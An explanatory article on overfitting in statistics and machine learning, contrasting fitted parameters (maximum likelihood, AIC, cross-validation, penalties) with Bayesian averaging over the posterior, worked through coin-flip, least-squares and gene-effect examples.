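# Overfitting, and why averaging over unknown parameters protects against it better than tuning them

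## Fitting a model and averaging over its parameters

A model overfits when it follows the noise in its data so closely that a simpler model, or the same model fitted less closely, would predict new data better. In an extreme case, a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point exactly, measurement errors included, but swing so wildly between the points that it predicts new measurements there badly.

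An analyst can guard against overfitting in two broad ways. The first is to limit the number of parameters in the model, or penalise extreme values of them, and then fit the model. The second is to average the predictions of all the parameter settings that are plausible given the data, without fitting, and give more weight to the more plausible ones. This is the Bayesian approach, named after Bayes' rule, the formula used to calculate the weights.

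A coin example can illustrate both approaches. In *Probabilistic Models*, lecture notes from the University of Toronto, Grosse supposes that someone flips a coin twice and gets heads both times. The task is to estimate the probability that the next flip also lands heads.

### Maximum likelihood

A *model* is a rule that gives probabilities to possible data. The coin model has two assumptions: every flip lands heads with the same probability, θ, and no flip affects another. The number θ is a *parameter*, an unknown number that helps determine the probabilities the model gives to data. Once someone picks a value for θ, the model gives a particular sequence with h heads and t tails the probability

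θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ.

For two heads this is θ². Statisticians call the expression the *likelihood* when the data are fixed and θ varies. It is not a probability distribution over θ, because the area under θ² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and a distribution must have an area of 1.

*Maximum likelihood* means choosing the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. For coin flips, that value is the fraction that came up heads, h/(h + t). After two heads in two flips it is 1, so the fitted model predicts heads with certainty. But a fair coin lands heads twice in a row one time in four, so two flips are weak evidence for that prediction. Probabilistic predictions are usually scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so a single later tail would give this model a score of minus infinity. The model overfits badly even though it has only one parameter, because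 two flips are too few to estimate that parameter reliably.

A parameter that an analyst sets to its single best-scoring value, as here, is a *tuned* or *optimised* parameter.

### Prior, posterior and the average

The Bayesian method gives θ a probability distribution. The *prior* is the distribution before accounting for the data, and the *posterior* is the distribution after. For the coin, the simplest prior is uniform, which treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the total area is 1. With a uniform prior and two heads, the posterior is proportional to θ². The area under θ² from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the posterior density is 3θ².

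That 1/3 is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability the model gives to the data after averaging over its parameters under the prior.

The posterior favours high values of θ, but it still gives a probability of 1/8 to values below one half and about 73% to values below 0.9. One way to use it is to take its highest point, the *MAP estimate* (for "maximum a posteriori"). The density 3θ² is highest at θ = 1, so the MAP estimate again predicts heads with certainty. A uniform prior gives every value the same weight, so the MAP estimate under it always equals the maximum likelihood estimate. A non-uniform prior penalises the values it gives less weight. Grosse works the example with a prior proportional to θ(1 − θ), which peaks at one half, and the MAP estimate falls to 3/4.

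The other option is to keep the whole posterior and average over it. The result is the *posterior predictive distribution*:

p(new data | data) = ∫ p(new data | θ) p(θ | data) dθ.

The first factor inside the integral is the prediction given one value of θ, and the second is the posterior weight of that value. Given θ, the probability of heads on the next flip is θ, so the averaged probability is the integral of θ × 3θ² from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. The forecasts of 1 and 3/4 use the same model, data and prior, and differ only because the first comes from maximising and the second from averaging.

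The general rule takes one more line. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ from 0 to 1 equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. After h heads in n flips, with t = n − h tails, the posterior is θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ divided by its own integral. The predictive probability of heads is therefore a ratio of two such integrals, the upper one with an extra factor of θ:

[(h + 1)! t! / (n + 2)!] ÷ [h! t! / (n + 1)!] = (h + 1) / (n + 2).

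This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It gives the same answer as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the data and taking the fraction of heads. The imaginary flips matter a lot when n is 2 and very little when n is 100. After 55 heads in 100 flips, maximum likelihood gives 0.55 and the rule gives 56/102, or about 0.549. This convergence is typical. *Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2026) notes that Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians mostly agree about models with few parameters when the sample is large. The choice between tuning and averaging matters most when there is little data relative to the number of unknown parameters.

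Averaging over θ gives the same forecast for the next flip as setting θ to 3/4, but a different forecast for the next two flips. Averaging gives two heads a probability of 3/5 (the integral of θ² × 3θ²), while setting θ to 3/4 gives 9/16. The averaged forecast is higher because the first new head would itself be evidence that the coin favours heads. The statistician Radford Neal explains in his 2004 conference tutorial, *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, that usually no single parameter value can reproduce the predictions that averaging gives.

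### Hyperparameters and latent variables

The uniform prior is one of the beta distributions, whose densities are proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. The parameters of the prior, a and b, are called *hyperparameters*. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform prior, and raising them together concentrates the prior more tightly around one half. The predictive probability of heads becomes (h + a)/(n + a + b). After two heads in two flips, it is 3/4 with a = b = 1, 2/3 with a = b = 2, and about 0.51 with a = b = 50, because two flips have little effect on such a concentrated prior.

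Now suppose a jar holds a hundred coins, each with its own probability of heads, and someone flips each coin twice. The hundred probabilities are *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities with their own probability distribution in the model. Here that is a beta distribution with hyperparameters a and b. Models often have one latent variable per person, document or group, such as each student's ability in a model of exam results. The coins' probabilities all depend on a and b, so if most coins land heads twice, that is evidence about a and b, and therefore about a coin that nobody has flipped yet. Neal describes both latent variables and hyperparameters as devices for modelling dependencies in a manageable way.

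An analyst with such a jar can mix the methods, for instance by averaging over the hundred latent probabilities while tuning a and b.

### Averaging by random draws

The coin's integral is easy, but most models have integrals that nobody can solve on paper. The standard substitute is to draw K values of the parameter at random from the posterior, work out the prediction each would make, and take the plain average:

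p(new data | data) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(new data | θₖ), summing over the draws k = 1 to K.

The sum includes no weights because values with high posterior density already appear often among the draws, and improbable values appear rarely.

For the coin, a random number generator is enough to do this without the formula for the posterior. Each trial picks θ uniformly between 0 and 1, simulates two flips of a coin with that θ, and keeps the value only if both land heads. About a third of the values are kept, which is the marginal likelihood again, and the kept values are draws from the posterior. Their average approaches 3/4 as more are kept, with a typical error of about 0.02 for 100 kept values and 0.002 for 10,000.

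Neal's tutorial applies the same idea to a model in which a straight line separates two classes of points in the plane. Neal drew 10,000 lines from the prior, and 450 of them put all seven observed points on the correct side. The predicted probability that a new point belongs to a class is the fraction of those 450 lines that place it there. This probability changes gradually from 0 to 1 across the region where the data leave the class uncertain, whereas any single line would classify every point with certainty.

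Only 4.5% of the lines survived a data set of seven points, and with realistic data practically none would. Practitioners therefore mostly use Markov chain samplers, which start at some parameter value and repeatedly make random changes to it. The rule for making these changes ensures that, in the long run, the sampler spends time in each region of values in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The analyst discards an initial stretch of values and uses the rest as the draws. Gibbs sampling, a common version, redraws one unknown at a time.

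### Two meanings of "overfitting"

Disputes about whether Bayesian methods overfit often depend on what "overfit" means. The statistician Yuling Yao separates two meanings in a postscript to the blog post *Bayes is guaranteed to overfit* (2023). Overfitting can mean that a model's error is higher on new data than on the data it learned from, or that a complicated model predicts new data worse than a simpler one would.

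The difference in error is the *generalisation gap*. The error on new data is an average over everything the process could produce, and a test set only estimates it (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). When a model predicts outcomes from inputs, "new data" can mean new outcomes at the old inputs, or new inputs as well as new outcomes. In *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, Curth (2024) observes that much of classical statistics measured error in the first setting, while machine learning uses the second, and shows that familiar claims about model complexity can hold in one and fail in the other. Coin flips have no inputs, so this ambiguity does not arise for them.

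The two meanings do not coincide in the coin example. The table gives the average error per flip, measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The last row is for a model that has no parameters and treats the coin as fair.

| Forecast for heads | The two old flips | New flips, fair coin | New flips, coin that lands heads 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
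| Maximum likelihood: 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Averaging, uniform prior: 3/4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| No parameter: 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Averaging leaves a generalisation gap with either coin. For a coin whose true probability of heads is θ, the gap is (1 − θ) log 3, which is positive for every coin that can land tails. The averaged forecast does worse than the simpler model's fixed forecast of one half if the coin is fair, and better if the coin lands heads more than about 63% of the time. So a gap alone is not evidence that one should have used a simpler model.

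Gelman (2023), in a reply also titled *Bayes is guaranteed to overfit*, accepts that all fitting is overfitting if a gap between training and test error is enough to count, and doubts that the term has any general definition. It is clearer to call that gap the "generalisation gap" and to use "overfitting" only when a simpler or less closely fitted model would have predicted better.

### Finite dimension

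A model has *finite dimension* when its number of parameters is fixed before the data arrive. The coin model has one parameter, however many times the coin is flipped. *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) gives the example of a model that sorts data into a preset number of clusters, which may suit one data set but be wrong for a larger one. In a *nonparametric* model, by contrast, the hidden structure grows with the data, so new observations can bring new clusters (Gershman and Blei, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, 2011).

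A finite model can be large. One of Neal's illustrations is a neural network with two inputs, one output and 10,000 internal units, which has 40,001 parameters. Neal treats infinite models as the limit that such networks approach as they grow. The definition also doesn't restrict the number of latent variables, which usually increases with the number of people or coins in the data.

There are three competing views about models of this kind. According to the textbook account, which *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) repeats, a model overfits when it is too complex for the amount of data, so an analyst must limit or penalise its parameters to suit the data. Neal argues in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* that an analyst who averages need not use a smaller model for a small data set. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Bayesian model choice* give the reason that a fully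 Bayesian procedure fits no parameters and so, strictly speaking, cannot overfit. Yao counters that Bayesian models overfit too, in the sense that they always have a generalisation gap, whatever the model and prior.

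## The view that fitted parameters must be limited to suit the data

According to the textbook calculation, each fitted parameter lowers the error on the data used to fit it and adds to the error on new data, and both effects shrink as the data grow. The calculation is short and exact for least squares, the most familiar way to fit a curve.

### What each fitted coefficient costs

Suppose an outcome y depends on inputs x through an unknown function f, plus noise: y = f(x) + ε. The noise has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent across observations. The analyst has n observations and models f as a weighted sum of p known functions of the inputs, such as the powers of x in a polynomial. *Least squares* sets the p weights, or coefficients, to minimise the sum of squared differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. If the noise is normally distributed, this is the same as maximum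 likelihood.

The n outcomes together make one point in a space of n dimensions. The sets of fitted outcomes that the model can produce form a flat subspace of p dimensions, and least squares picks the point of it that lies closest to the data. Assume for now that f itself lies in the subspace. The fit then leaves f untouched and splits the noise into a part inside the subspace, which the fit absorbs, and a part perpendicular to it, which remains as the residual. The noise has variance σ² in each of the n directions, so the absorbed part has an average squared length of pσ² and the residual has (n − p)σ². Dividing the latter by n gives the expected training error per observation:

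σ²(1 − p/n).

Now let new outcomes arrive at the same inputs. Their own noise contributes σ² per observation. The fitted values are still wrong by the noise they absorbed, which contributes pσ²/n. The old and new noise are independent, so the two contributions add up:

σ²(1 + p/n).

The generalisation gap is therefore 2σ²p/n. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, note that adding this to the training error gives Mallows' Cp, an unbiased estimate of the error on new outcomes.

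If the model cannot represent f exactly, both errors increase by the *squared bias*, which is the average squared distance between f and the closest function the model can represent. More coefficients usually reduce the squared bias, so adding them has a benefit as well as a drawback. For example, let σ² = 1, and let the squared bias be 0.5 with two coefficients, 0.05 with five and 0.01 with ten.

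| Coefficients | Squared bias | Training error, n = 20 | Error on new outcomes, n = 20 | Training error, n = 200 | Error on new outcomes, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.025 | 1.075 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.51 | 0.96 | 1.06 |

The training error falls with every added coefficient, so it is useless for choosing among the models. With 20 observations, the error on new outcomes falls and then rises in the textbook U shape, and five coefficients do best. With 200 observations, ten do best. Going from five coefficients to ten removes 0.04 of squared bias and adds 5/n of absorbed noise, so it reduces the error on new outcomes once n exceeds 125. In this sense the right number of fitted parameters depends on the amount of data, even though f stays the same.

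Rosset and Tibshirani proved that the expected error of least squares is at least as large at new inputs as at those used for the fit. If the p functions are normally distributed inputs with mean zero, fitting the noise adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected error at new inputs, compared with σ²p/n at the old ones. For ten coefficients and 20 observations, that is 1.11σ² instead of 0.5σ².

### Bias and variance

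The same trade-off exists for methods that have no coefficients to count. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought it to the attention of neural network researchers. Imagine collecting many data sets from the same process and fitting the model to each. At a given input, the predictions f̂ vary from one data set to the next around some average m. The error of a prediction splits into two parts, f̂ − f = (f̂ − m) + (m − f). Squaring this and averaging over the data sets gives

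average of (f̂ − f)² = average of (f̂ − m)² + (m − f)².

The cross term vanishes because f̂ − m averages to zero. The first term on the right is the *variance*, which measures how much the prediction depends on the particular data set. The second is the squared bias, which would remain even if we averaged the predictions from endless data sets. For least squares at the old inputs, the average variance is σ²p/n.

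A curve drawn through every observation has no bias at those points, but its variance there is the full noise variance σ². A function fixed in advance has no variance, but its bias is the full difference between it and the true function. A nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the average outcome of the k closest observations, moves from the first extreme towards the second as k goes from 1 to n. Geman and colleagues' "dilemma" is that a learner flexible enough to approximate almost any function has high variance unless its training set is very large.

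Geman and colleagues also explain how a network's flexibility should depend on the amount of data. A network of fixed size cannot represent every function, so for some functions it will stay biased however many examples it gets. To approach the truth in all cases, the network has to grow with the data, but slowly enough that the variance still goes to zero. Their experiments support this only in part. On artificial data, adding internal units to a network raised the variance, as expected. On handwritten digits the results were more complicated. They point out that stopping the fitting before it converges can hold down the variance of a large network, so the number of weights is an imperfect measure of flexibility.

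### Why Akaike's criterion subtracts one unit per parameter

In the 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a correction like Mallows' for any model fitted by maximum likelihood. It applies to the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Prediction depends on the log likelihood that the same fitted model would give, on average, to a fresh data set of the same size, and this is lower than the value for the original data by about one unit per parameter.

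Kitagawa (2025) reviews the derivation in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*. It is easiest to follow with a single parameter. Let θ̂ be the fitted value and θ₀ the value that would predict new data best on average.

On the old data θ̂ scores higher than θ₀, because the analyst chose it to score highest. Near its peak the log likelihood is roughly a parabola, and at a distance d from the peak it has dropped by d²/(2s²), where s is the standard error, the typical distance between θ̂ and θ₀. When d is the distance between θ̂ and θ₀, d²/s² averages 1, so the advantage of θ̂ averages one half. On new data the expected log likelihood peaks at θ₀ with about the same curvature, so θ̂ scores lower than θ₀ by one half on average. The average score of θ₀ is the same on old and new data, because θ₀ does not depend on the old data, so θ̂ scores one unit higher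 on the old data than on new data, on average.

With k parameters, one can choose coordinates in which the errors of estimation are independent, and each coordinate adds its own unit. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) reaches the same total, half of it from the error of the estimate and half from scoring that estimate on the data that produced it. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, is

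AIC = −2 × (maximised log likelihood) + 2k,

and the analyst picks the model with the lowest value. The factor of −2 is a convention. The criterion agrees with the least-squares result. With normal noise of known variance, the log likelihood is a constant minus the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ². The gap of 2σ²p/n per observation, multiplied by n and divided by 2σ², is exactly p.

The derivation uses two approximations, and Kitagawa's simulations show how far off each can be. The parabola is accurate only with enough data. When Kitagawa fitted a normal distribution, which has two parameters, to normally distributed data, the correction needed was 2.27 with 25 observations and 2.06 with 100, against Akaike's 2. The two curvatures match only if the model is right. When the data came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the correction needed was 3.87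 with 25 observations and still 3.50 with 1,600, so more data do not remove this error. A version of the criterion that Takeuchi published in 1976 replaces k with a quantity that allows for a wrong model, and in this case its theoretical value is 3.5. But the quantity has to be estimated from the data, and with 25 observations the average estimate was only 2.59. Akaike's constant is a good approximation for a roughly correct model with many observations per parameter, and it tends to be too lenient otherwise.

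### Testing on data left out of the fit

Instead of using a formula, cross-validation fits each candidate model to part of the data, measures its error on the rest, and picks the model with the lowest error. The ten-fold version fits each model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and averages the ten errors. Geman and colleagues reproduce an example with 100 noisy observations of a smooth curve. One fit was too smooth to follow the curve, and another followed the noise. Cross-validation chose an intermediate amount of smoothing, which produced a fit close to the true curve.

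The method measures the error of a model fitted to only some of the available observations. In the example above, if the analyst fits to 100 of the 200 observations and tests on the other 100, the expected errors are 1.10 with five coefficients and 1.11 with ten. Five therefore looks better on average, although ten is the better choice for the full 200. Ten-fold cross-validation fits to 180 observations at a time, and ten coefficients then have the lower expected error (about 1.066, against 1.078 for five), but it takes ten times as many fits.

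The most extreme form of cross-validation leaves out one observation at a time, which requires n fits for n observations. Rosset and Tibshirani describe the result as an almost unbiased estimate of the error at new inputs, though one with rather high variance. Least squares needs only a single fit, because the error on each left-out observation equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h is the weight that the observation has in its own fitted value. These weights add up to p, the number of coefficients, so the correction is larger on average when there are more coefficients per observation.

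Cross-validation makes fewer assumptions than Akaike's criterion. It assumes only that future observations resemble the present ones, not that the model is correct or that the log-likelihood is close to a parabola. But its estimates are noisy. A difference of about 0.01 between two models is small compared with the random variation in 200 squared errors, so the analyst will often pick the slightly worse model, though the resulting loss is equally small.

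### Penalties and early stopping

An analyst can keep all the coefficients and discourage large values instead of removing some of them. *Ridge regression* minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the noise is normal, the result is the MAP estimate under a normal prior centred on zero.

A single coefficient shows why this helps. Let its true value be w, and let its least-squares estimate be unbiased with variance v. Multiply the estimate by a factor c between 0 and 1. The expected squared error becomes

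c²v + (1 − c)²w²,

where the first term is variance and the second is squared bias. At c = 1 the error is v. Reducing c slightly lowers the first term at once, while the second starts from zero and grows only with the square of the reduction, so a little shrinkage always helps. The best factor is w²/(w² + v). If w² equals v, that is one half, and it halves the error. With ten times as much data v falls to a tenth, and the best factor rises to about 0.91. As with the number of coefficients, the data should decide how much restraint is right.

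Penalties also change how parameters should be counted. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) starts from a theorem by the statistician Bradley Efron that holds for any fitting method. On new outcomes at the old inputs, the generalisation gap is 2σ²/n times the method's *degrees of freedom*, a measure of how strongly each fitted value responds to the observation it is fitted to. For least squares, the degrees of freedom equal p. If a penalty multiplies every least-squares coefficient by c, they equal cp, so ten coefficients shrunk by half have the same gap as five unshrunk ones. The measure cannot distinguish between models that fit their data exactly, because it equals n for all of them, including those that predict well despite having more parameters than data.

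The *lasso* penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. Rosset and Tibshirani report that, for normal noise, its gap is 2σ²/n times the expected number of nonzero coefficients. Using the same data to choose which coefficients to keep would by itself widen the gap, but shrinking the remaining ones compensates for this.

The difficulty with any penalty is choosing its strength. The best factor depends on w, which is unknown, and a penalty strong enough to suppress the noise also shrinks the large coefficients that are real. Analysts usually try a range of strengths and cross-validate each, so 20 strengths with ten folds take 200 fits. (Bayesian practitioners often maximise the marginal likelihood instead, which leaves no data out.)

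*Early stopping* takes less computation. Methods such as gradient descent start from small coefficients and improve them step by step, and the analyst stops when the error on a held-out set begins to rise. Suppose a single coefficient starts at zero and each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to its least-squares value. After ten steps the coefficient has covered 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the distance. Stopping there has the same effect as a penalty with c = 0.65. One training run therefore tries out a series of penalty strengths, and stopping early shortens the run. However, the held-out observations do not contribute to the fit unless the analyst trains again with them included.

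### Simplicity and prediction

Philosophers of science have long asked why scientists prefer a simple curve that roughly fits the data to a complicated one that fits better. In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave an answer based on Akaike's work. They define the *predictive accuracy* of a family of curves, such as all straight lines or all parabolas, as the log likelihood that the curve fitted to one data set gives to a second data set from the same source, averaged over both data sets. A family with more adjustable parameters fits more of the noise in the first data set, and Akaike's criterion estimates how much this lowers its predictive accuracy. On this account, simplicity matters because it improves predictions, so scientists need not assume that nature is simple.

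Forster and Sober raised an objection to their own account, which they called the sub-family problem. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, illustrate it with polynomials. Suppose a scientist compares polynomials of up to degree three, and the parabolas have the lowest AIC. The best-fitting cubic fits the data at least as well as the best parabola, but the cubics have a larger penalty because they have four adjustable coefficients. Suppose the scientist then defines a new family that contains only the best-fitting cubic. This family has no adjustable coefficients, so its penalty is zero, and no family of polynomials up to degree three can score better. If the scientist accepts the new family, simplicity has no effect, and the method just picks whichever curve fits best.

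Forster and Sober replied that an estimate can be right on average and still be known to be wrong in a particular case. In their analogy, someone weighs an object on a kitchen scale at 7 kg, flips a coin, and adds 10 kg for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. Over many repetitions the results average out to the true weight, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that 17 kg is too high. They argued that the score of the one-curve family is likewise known to be too good.

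Fatollahi and Alishahi think this reply is too sweeping. Suppose a theory had singled out the curve 5x³ + 6x² + 2x + 7 before anyone collected data, and the best-fitting cubic then turned out to be exactly that curve. The models and the data are the same as before, but the excellent fit is now strong evidence for the theory. They argue that the difference is that the scientist had a reason to consider the model that was independent of the current data, and that one can trust a balance of fit against simplicity only when there is such a reason. A Bayesian comparison of the two cases gives the same result. A good fit can greatly raise the probability of a curve whose prior probability was positive, but a prior probability of zero stays at zero.

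Their condition is convincing because the derivation of Akaike's criterion already depends on it. The argument that θ₀ scores equally well on old and new data works only if θ₀ does not depend on the old data. If someone copies four coefficients from the best fit, the resulting curve does depend on the old data, so its score is still too high by about four units of log likelihood, even if its family formally has no parameters. Fatollahi and Alishahi point out that the same problem arises when an analyst adds candidate models too freely. If the analyst uses the data to pick the best of a thousand fixed curves, the criterion makes no deduction for the search, because none of the curves has adjustable parameters.

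## The view that averaging removes the need to limit parameters

In the least-squares example, the best number of coefficients was five with 20 observations and ten with 200, although the same function produced the data both times. Bayesians regard this dependence on sample size as a by-product of fitting. An analyst's belief that a function needs ten coefficients is about the function, so having few observations is no reason to give it up.

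### Why the model should not shrink with the data

Neal argues in the 2004 tutorial that the model and prior should express what the analyst knows about the problem. In theory, the amount of data does not affect that knowledge, so a model that is right for a thousand observations is also right for ten. The University of Edinburgh notes give a polynomial as an example. Someone who knows that the data come from a ninth-order polynomial, which has ten coefficients, should use that model even with only five points. Infinitely many such polynomials pass through five points, so least squares cannot choose among them. The Bayesian analyst averages over all the plausible ones and gets a forecast with a sensible centre and a wide margin of error.

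Neal also finds small models hard to believe. He sees no reason to think that consumers come in exactly five types, or that a simple formula describes how climate, soil and disease affect the growth of trees. In *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) has the same doubt about small networks, since a real function is seldom the sum of three S-shaped curves. He therefore recommends a large network, but fitting one by maximum likelihood would overfit drastically, so the case for large models depends on averaging.

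On this view, analysts also do not need to consider the trade-off between bias and variance. Neal's tutorial argues that both depend on the true function, which is unknown, so an analyst cannot simply pick the method that minimises their sum.

Neal's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* attributes overfitting in neural networks to the search for a single "optimal" set of weights. The Edinburgh notes similarly point out that Bayesian procedures don't fit anything. Both arguments rule out overfitting only if it means choosing parameter values that match the noise. A simpler model might still predict better, and ruling that out would require a proof.

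### Why no other forecast does better on average

The statistician John Aitchison published the central result in 1975. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (Clarke and Yao, 2023) gives the following short version of the proof.

Suppose we draw θ from the prior, then draw both the old data y and a new observation z from the model with that θ. The analyst sees y and can choose any probability distribution q as a forecast for z. The loss is −log q(z), the same measure as in the coin table.

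After the analyst sees y, the posterior gives the probabilities for θ, so the new observation follows the posterior predictive distribution, with probabilities m(z).

The expected loss of the forecast q is

−Σ m(z) log q(z) = −Σ m(z) log m(z) + Σ m(z) log [m(z)/q(z)],

where the sums run over the possible values of z. The first term on the right does not involve q, so the analyst can do nothing about it. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between m and q, and it is never negative. This follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, with q(z)/m(z) in place of x:

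Σ m(z) log [q(z)/m(z)] ≤ Σ m(z) [q(z)/m(z) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

Reversing the sign gives the claim. The divergence is zero only if q equals the posterior predictive distribution m everywhere, so m has the lowest expected loss. This holds for every possible y, so it also holds on average over data sets.

The coin table supports this. Of the coins drawn from the uniform prior that have landed heads twice, about three in four will land heads on the next flip. The table's last column therefore applies to them, and the averaged forecast has the lowest loss in that column. A forecast of 0.9 would also do worse, with a loss of 0.65 compared with 0.56 for the averaged forecast.

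The proof holds for any forecast q computed from y, whether it comes from a smaller model, a penalised fit or a model chosen by cross-validation. None of these can do better on average. The proof also doesn't depend on the number of observations or parameters, so the balance between them stops mattering. A similar argument shows that the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate.

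The result also covers forecasts that plug a single estimate into the model. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012) points out that, for normal data with an unknown mean, the posterior predictive distribution does not match the model's forecast for any single parameter value, unless the prior puts all its weight on one value. Apart from that exception, plugging in an estimate therefore always does worse on average than averaging over the posterior. Aitchison showed that, when the noise variance is known and the prior treats all means as equally plausible, averaging beats plugging in the maximum likelihood estimate whatever the true mean is. Maximum likelihood centres the forecast on the average of n observations and gives it the variance of the noise. Averaging uses the same centre but multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/n to allow for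 the error in the centre. Compared with someone who knows the true mean, maximum likelihood loses an extra 1/(2n) per new observation, and averaging loses an extra ½ log(1 + 1/n).

With one observation, the extra loss is 0.50 for the plug-in forecast and 0.35 for the averaged one, but with ten it is 0.050 and 0.048. The gap generally shrinks this way as the number of observations grows. According to *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007), the leading term of the extra loss is p/(2n) for both kinds of forecast, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. So under a flat prior, averaging helps noticeably only when there are few observations per parameter.

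### What the result does not promise

The proof averages over parameter values drawn from the prior, but a particular problem has only one true value. When the coin was fair, the averaged forecast of 3/4 did worse than a fixed forecast of 1/2. If half the coefficients in a regression are truly zero, an analyst who happens to leave out exactly those will usually predict better than one who averages over them all. The theorem implies only that a method that beats averaging for some parameter values must do worse for others, by at least as much when weighted by the prior.

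The theorem's value depends on what the prior represents. If the coins in a jar really have uniformly distributed probabilities of heads, the theorem describes the results of a long series of bets. If the prior expresses one person's beliefs about a single unknown quantity, the theorem shows that no other forecast should look better to that person, but someone with different beliefs may reasonably prefer another. Neal accepts this point in his tutorial and warns that results have no justification if the analyst chose the model and prior without regard for the actual situation. With a bad enough prior, a smaller model can predict better even on average.

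### Many small effects

To see what averaging can gain, suppose a biologist measures the effect of each of p genes on a plant's height once, with noise of variance v = 0.02. Each effect comes from a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/p, so the squared effects add up to 1 on average, however many genes there are.

Using the raw measurements as estimates gives an expected squared error of v per effect, or pv in total. The posterior mean multiplies each measurement by a factor

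c = (1/p) / (1/p + v) = 1/(1 + pv).

This is the formula for the best shrinkage of a single coefficient, with the prior variance in place of the unknown w². Putting this c into the error formula c²v + (1 − c)²/p and adding up over the p effects gives a total expected error of

v / (1/p + v).

The biologist could instead limit the model by keeping some of the raw measurements and setting the other effects to zero. Keeping a measurement gives an expected squared error of v and dropping it gives 1/p, so it is better to keep all of them when p is below 50 and drop all of them when p is above 50. Looking at the measurements first does not help. Given a measurement x, the posterior for the effect centres on cx. If c is greater than one half, cx is closer to x than to zero, whatever the size of x, and if c is less than one half, cx is always closer to zero.

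| Number of effects | Factor c | Raw measurements | Best rule that keeps or drops | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |

The error of the raw measurements grows in proportion to p, while that of the posterior mean never reaches 1, which is the error from guessing zero for every effect. At 500 effects the posterior mean does only slightly better than those guesses, because each measurement contains much more noise than signal. What the biologist gains at that point is mostly safety: estimating 500 effects does no harm. (A MAP estimate would give the same numbers, because the peak of a normal posterior is also its mean.)

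The normal prior matters here. If a few genes had large effects and the rest had none, keeping only the largest measurements could beat this posterior mean. The Bayesian remedy would be a prior with most of its weight near zero and some on large values.

### Why the prior must narrow as parameters are added

Suppose the biologist had instead given every effect a prior variance of 1, whatever the number of genes. With 500 genes, the factor c would be 0.98 and the total error would be about 9.6, nearly as bad as with the raw measurements. This prior implies that the squares of the 500 effects add up to about 500, when they actually add up to about 1. The mismatch is easy to miss because a variance of 1 might seem cautious for any single effect.

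The same thing happens in regression, where a prediction is a sum of p terms. If each predictor has variance 1 and each coefficient has an independent prior with variance s², the prior variance of a prediction is about ps². *Intuitive Joint Priors for Bayesian Linear Multilevel Models* (2022) shows that when s² = 1, the implied prior for R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors explain, concentrates near 1 as the number of predictors grows. If the noise also has variance 1, R² is typically around 0.9 with ten predictors and 0.99 with a hundred. An analyst who meant to assume very little has assumed that the predictors explain almost everything, and the posterior will then attribute some of the noise to them.

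In *Student grades and variable selection with projpred*, Vehtari (2023) predicts the mathematics grades of 407 Portuguese students from 26 predictors, such as study time and absences. With a flat prior on the coefficients, R² was 0.30 for the students in the data but only 0.18 when the model predicted each student's grade from the other students' data. Vehtari then used a prior on R² itself, with a mean of one third, that spreads the explained variation over the coefficients. The two figures became 0.22 and 0.20. The gain in predictions was small, and each figure is uncertain by about 0.03 or 0.04. The main improvement was that the model no longer appeared to explain far more than it could predict. Both analyses averaged over the posterior, so averaging alone was not enough to prevent overfitting.

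A simpler remedy is to divide the prior variance by the number of predictors, as in the gene example. Vehtari justifies this with a theorem that many independent predictors cannot all have large effects on the same outcome.

Neal (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, gives the corresponding rule for neural networks. The output of a network with one layer of m hidden units is a weighted sum of the units' values. To keep the spread of the output the same as m grows, the prior standard deviation of these weights must shrink in proportion to 1/√m. If it is 4 for one unit, it should be 0.4 for a hundred. Under this rule, the functions that the prior describes approach a limit as the network grows, so adding units to an already large network changes little.

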